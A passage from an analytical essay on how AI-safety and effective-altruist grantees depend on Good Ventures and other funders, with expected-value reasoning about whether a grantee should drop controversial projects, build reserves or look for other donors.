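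A group that lost its Good Ventures grant could not necessarily get the new money. The *Bulletin* lists no open application process for the OpenAI Foundation or Macroscopic, which together account for $350 million of the $780 million. The OpenAI Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a group that campaigns against AI companies may not want its money or expect to get it.

### Had Anthropic staff and other new donors changed the stakes?

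By late 2026, many people in AI safety expected a large increase in donations from Anthropic staff and other newly rich people in the industry. In August, EA Funds, which runs several effective altruist grant programmes, cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. But that money was still only expected, and EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund, which was open to a few grants on digital sentience, started with only about $1 million. The fund was replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 small grants since 2017.

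Coefficient Giving also said it was unclear how much new money would appear and when. There seems to be no public total for what Anthropic employees have given to AI safety groups. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicted that many of the new donors would turn to a few advisers, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview. A group with several donors might then still lose much of its income if one adviser stopped recommending it.

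Nobody appears to have updated Todd's 2024 figure that grantees often depended on Good Ventures for 80% of their funding. The field's overall figures suggest that average dependence may have fallen, but some grantees now have far more money at stake. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Epoch AI amount is more than double their support for it over the previous four years.

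Growth of this kind can make a group more cautious even if its main funder's share of the budget stays the same. The hypothetical group with a $2 million budget had reason to drop its $100,000 side project once the risk of losing its main funder passed 6.25%. If its budget grows to $6 million and the funder still pays 80%, it has $4.8 million at risk, and the threshold falls to about 2.1%. The threshold would return to 6.25% only if other donors were ready to replace two thirds of a lost grant.

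A typical grantee had more places to look for money in late 2026 than in 2024, but probably could not count on them to replace a Good Ventures grant. Good Ventures honoured its existing commitments when it left areas in 2024, so a multi-year award offers some protection by giving a group time to plan, but the group still has to find new funding once the award ends.

### Should grantees fear another exit less?

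Good Ventures' decision to reopen to digital minds is a real change, and it came within a year and a half. But Good Ventures had mainly refused to enter that field, so the decision is weak evidence that it would restore funding to areas it had left. It is also weak evidence that Good Ventures is open to persuasion, because Moskovitz had told people in 2024 that he already cared about digital minds. Supporters of insect welfare would have to convince him that their subject matters.

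There is no public evidence that persuasion worked. The subject may have become easier to defend because other funders had entered the field and Anthropic had hired a researcher to work on the welfare of AI models.

A grantee can run out of money during even a temporary exit. Suppose a group has reserves equal to six months of spending and loses a funder that provided 80% of its income. If it keeps spending at the same rate, its reserves will last seven and a half months, about half the time between Good Ventures' announcement and the reopening. It would have needed more than a year's spending in reserve to last until the reopening.

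The argument for continued caution is that the funding boundary can move without warning. Berger's update supports that premise, since he gave no reason for the change and promised clearer limits only for later. But dropping a project offers less protection if nobody can predict where the boundary will move.

Suppose a group with a $1.6 million grant has a controversial project worth $100,000. It thinks it has a 10% chance of losing the grant if it keeps the project and a 1% chance if it drops it. Dropping the project saves an expected $144,000, so the group should drop it. If the funder's limits are so unpredictable that the group would face a 6% risk even without the project, dropping it saves only $64,000, and the group should keep the project. Unpredictable limits are a better reason to build reserves and find other donors than to avoid controversial work.

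Other donors can change their rules suddenly too. In a mid-2026 conversation with Chen, who founded Manifund, Habryka said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had just blocked fast grants to all advocacy organisations. He said about 25 groups had expected such grants, and guessed that the change had delayed $3 million to $10 million. He also complained about the chilling effects of a new rule against anything resembling advocacy of violence, including jokes in which a fictional character advocates it. Habryka was preparing a rival platform, so he had an interest in criticising the fund, but he had also helped build its grant process.

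Grantees and people close to them have said little since October 2025 that would settle the argument. One researcher asked in response to Berger's update whether his project, which uses language models to imitate particular minds, would be of interest. One would hope to see such inquiries after a funder reopens an area, but he did not say he had held back before. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to such work, which suggests even people who followed the field closely were unsure what the update meant in practice.

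When Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a reader who maintained a list of funders hoped it would help the field focus on impact instead of public relations, so at least one well-informed person still saw a problem nine months after the update. But Redwood's and Epoch's expansion suggests that they didn't expect their main funder to leave suddenly, since a group with that expectation would be reluctant to grow so fast on the funder's money. The account of their plans comes from Coefficient Giving, though, and neither group seems to have said publicly whether the partial reversal affected its decisions.
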